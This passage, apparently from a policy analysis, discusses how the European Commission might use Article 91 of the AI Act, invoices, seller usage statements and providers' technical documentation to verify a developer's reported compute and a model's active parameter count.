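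The Commission can probably obtain the developer's copy of the invoices, since they support part of the reported total and Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request information from a model's provider to assess that provider's compliance. The seller's logs are harder to obtain. The seller is usually a model provider too, but it is not clear that the Commission could use Article 91 to investigate the seller's customer rather than the seller's own compliance. It could instead ask the developer to get a usage statement from the seller, much as Erben and colleagues suggest for cloud records, but the statement would not show purchases made under a false name or through a data vendor.

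The Commission may already be able to get the most important number in the worked case, the model's active parameter count. If the seller offers its model in the EU, it must keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, and the Commission can request it. An official with that documentation could replace the developer's guess of 200 billion active parameters with the real figure. Confidentiality rules would prevent the official from giving the figure to the developer, and it is not settled whether the Commission may use documents it requested for checking one company in a case against another.
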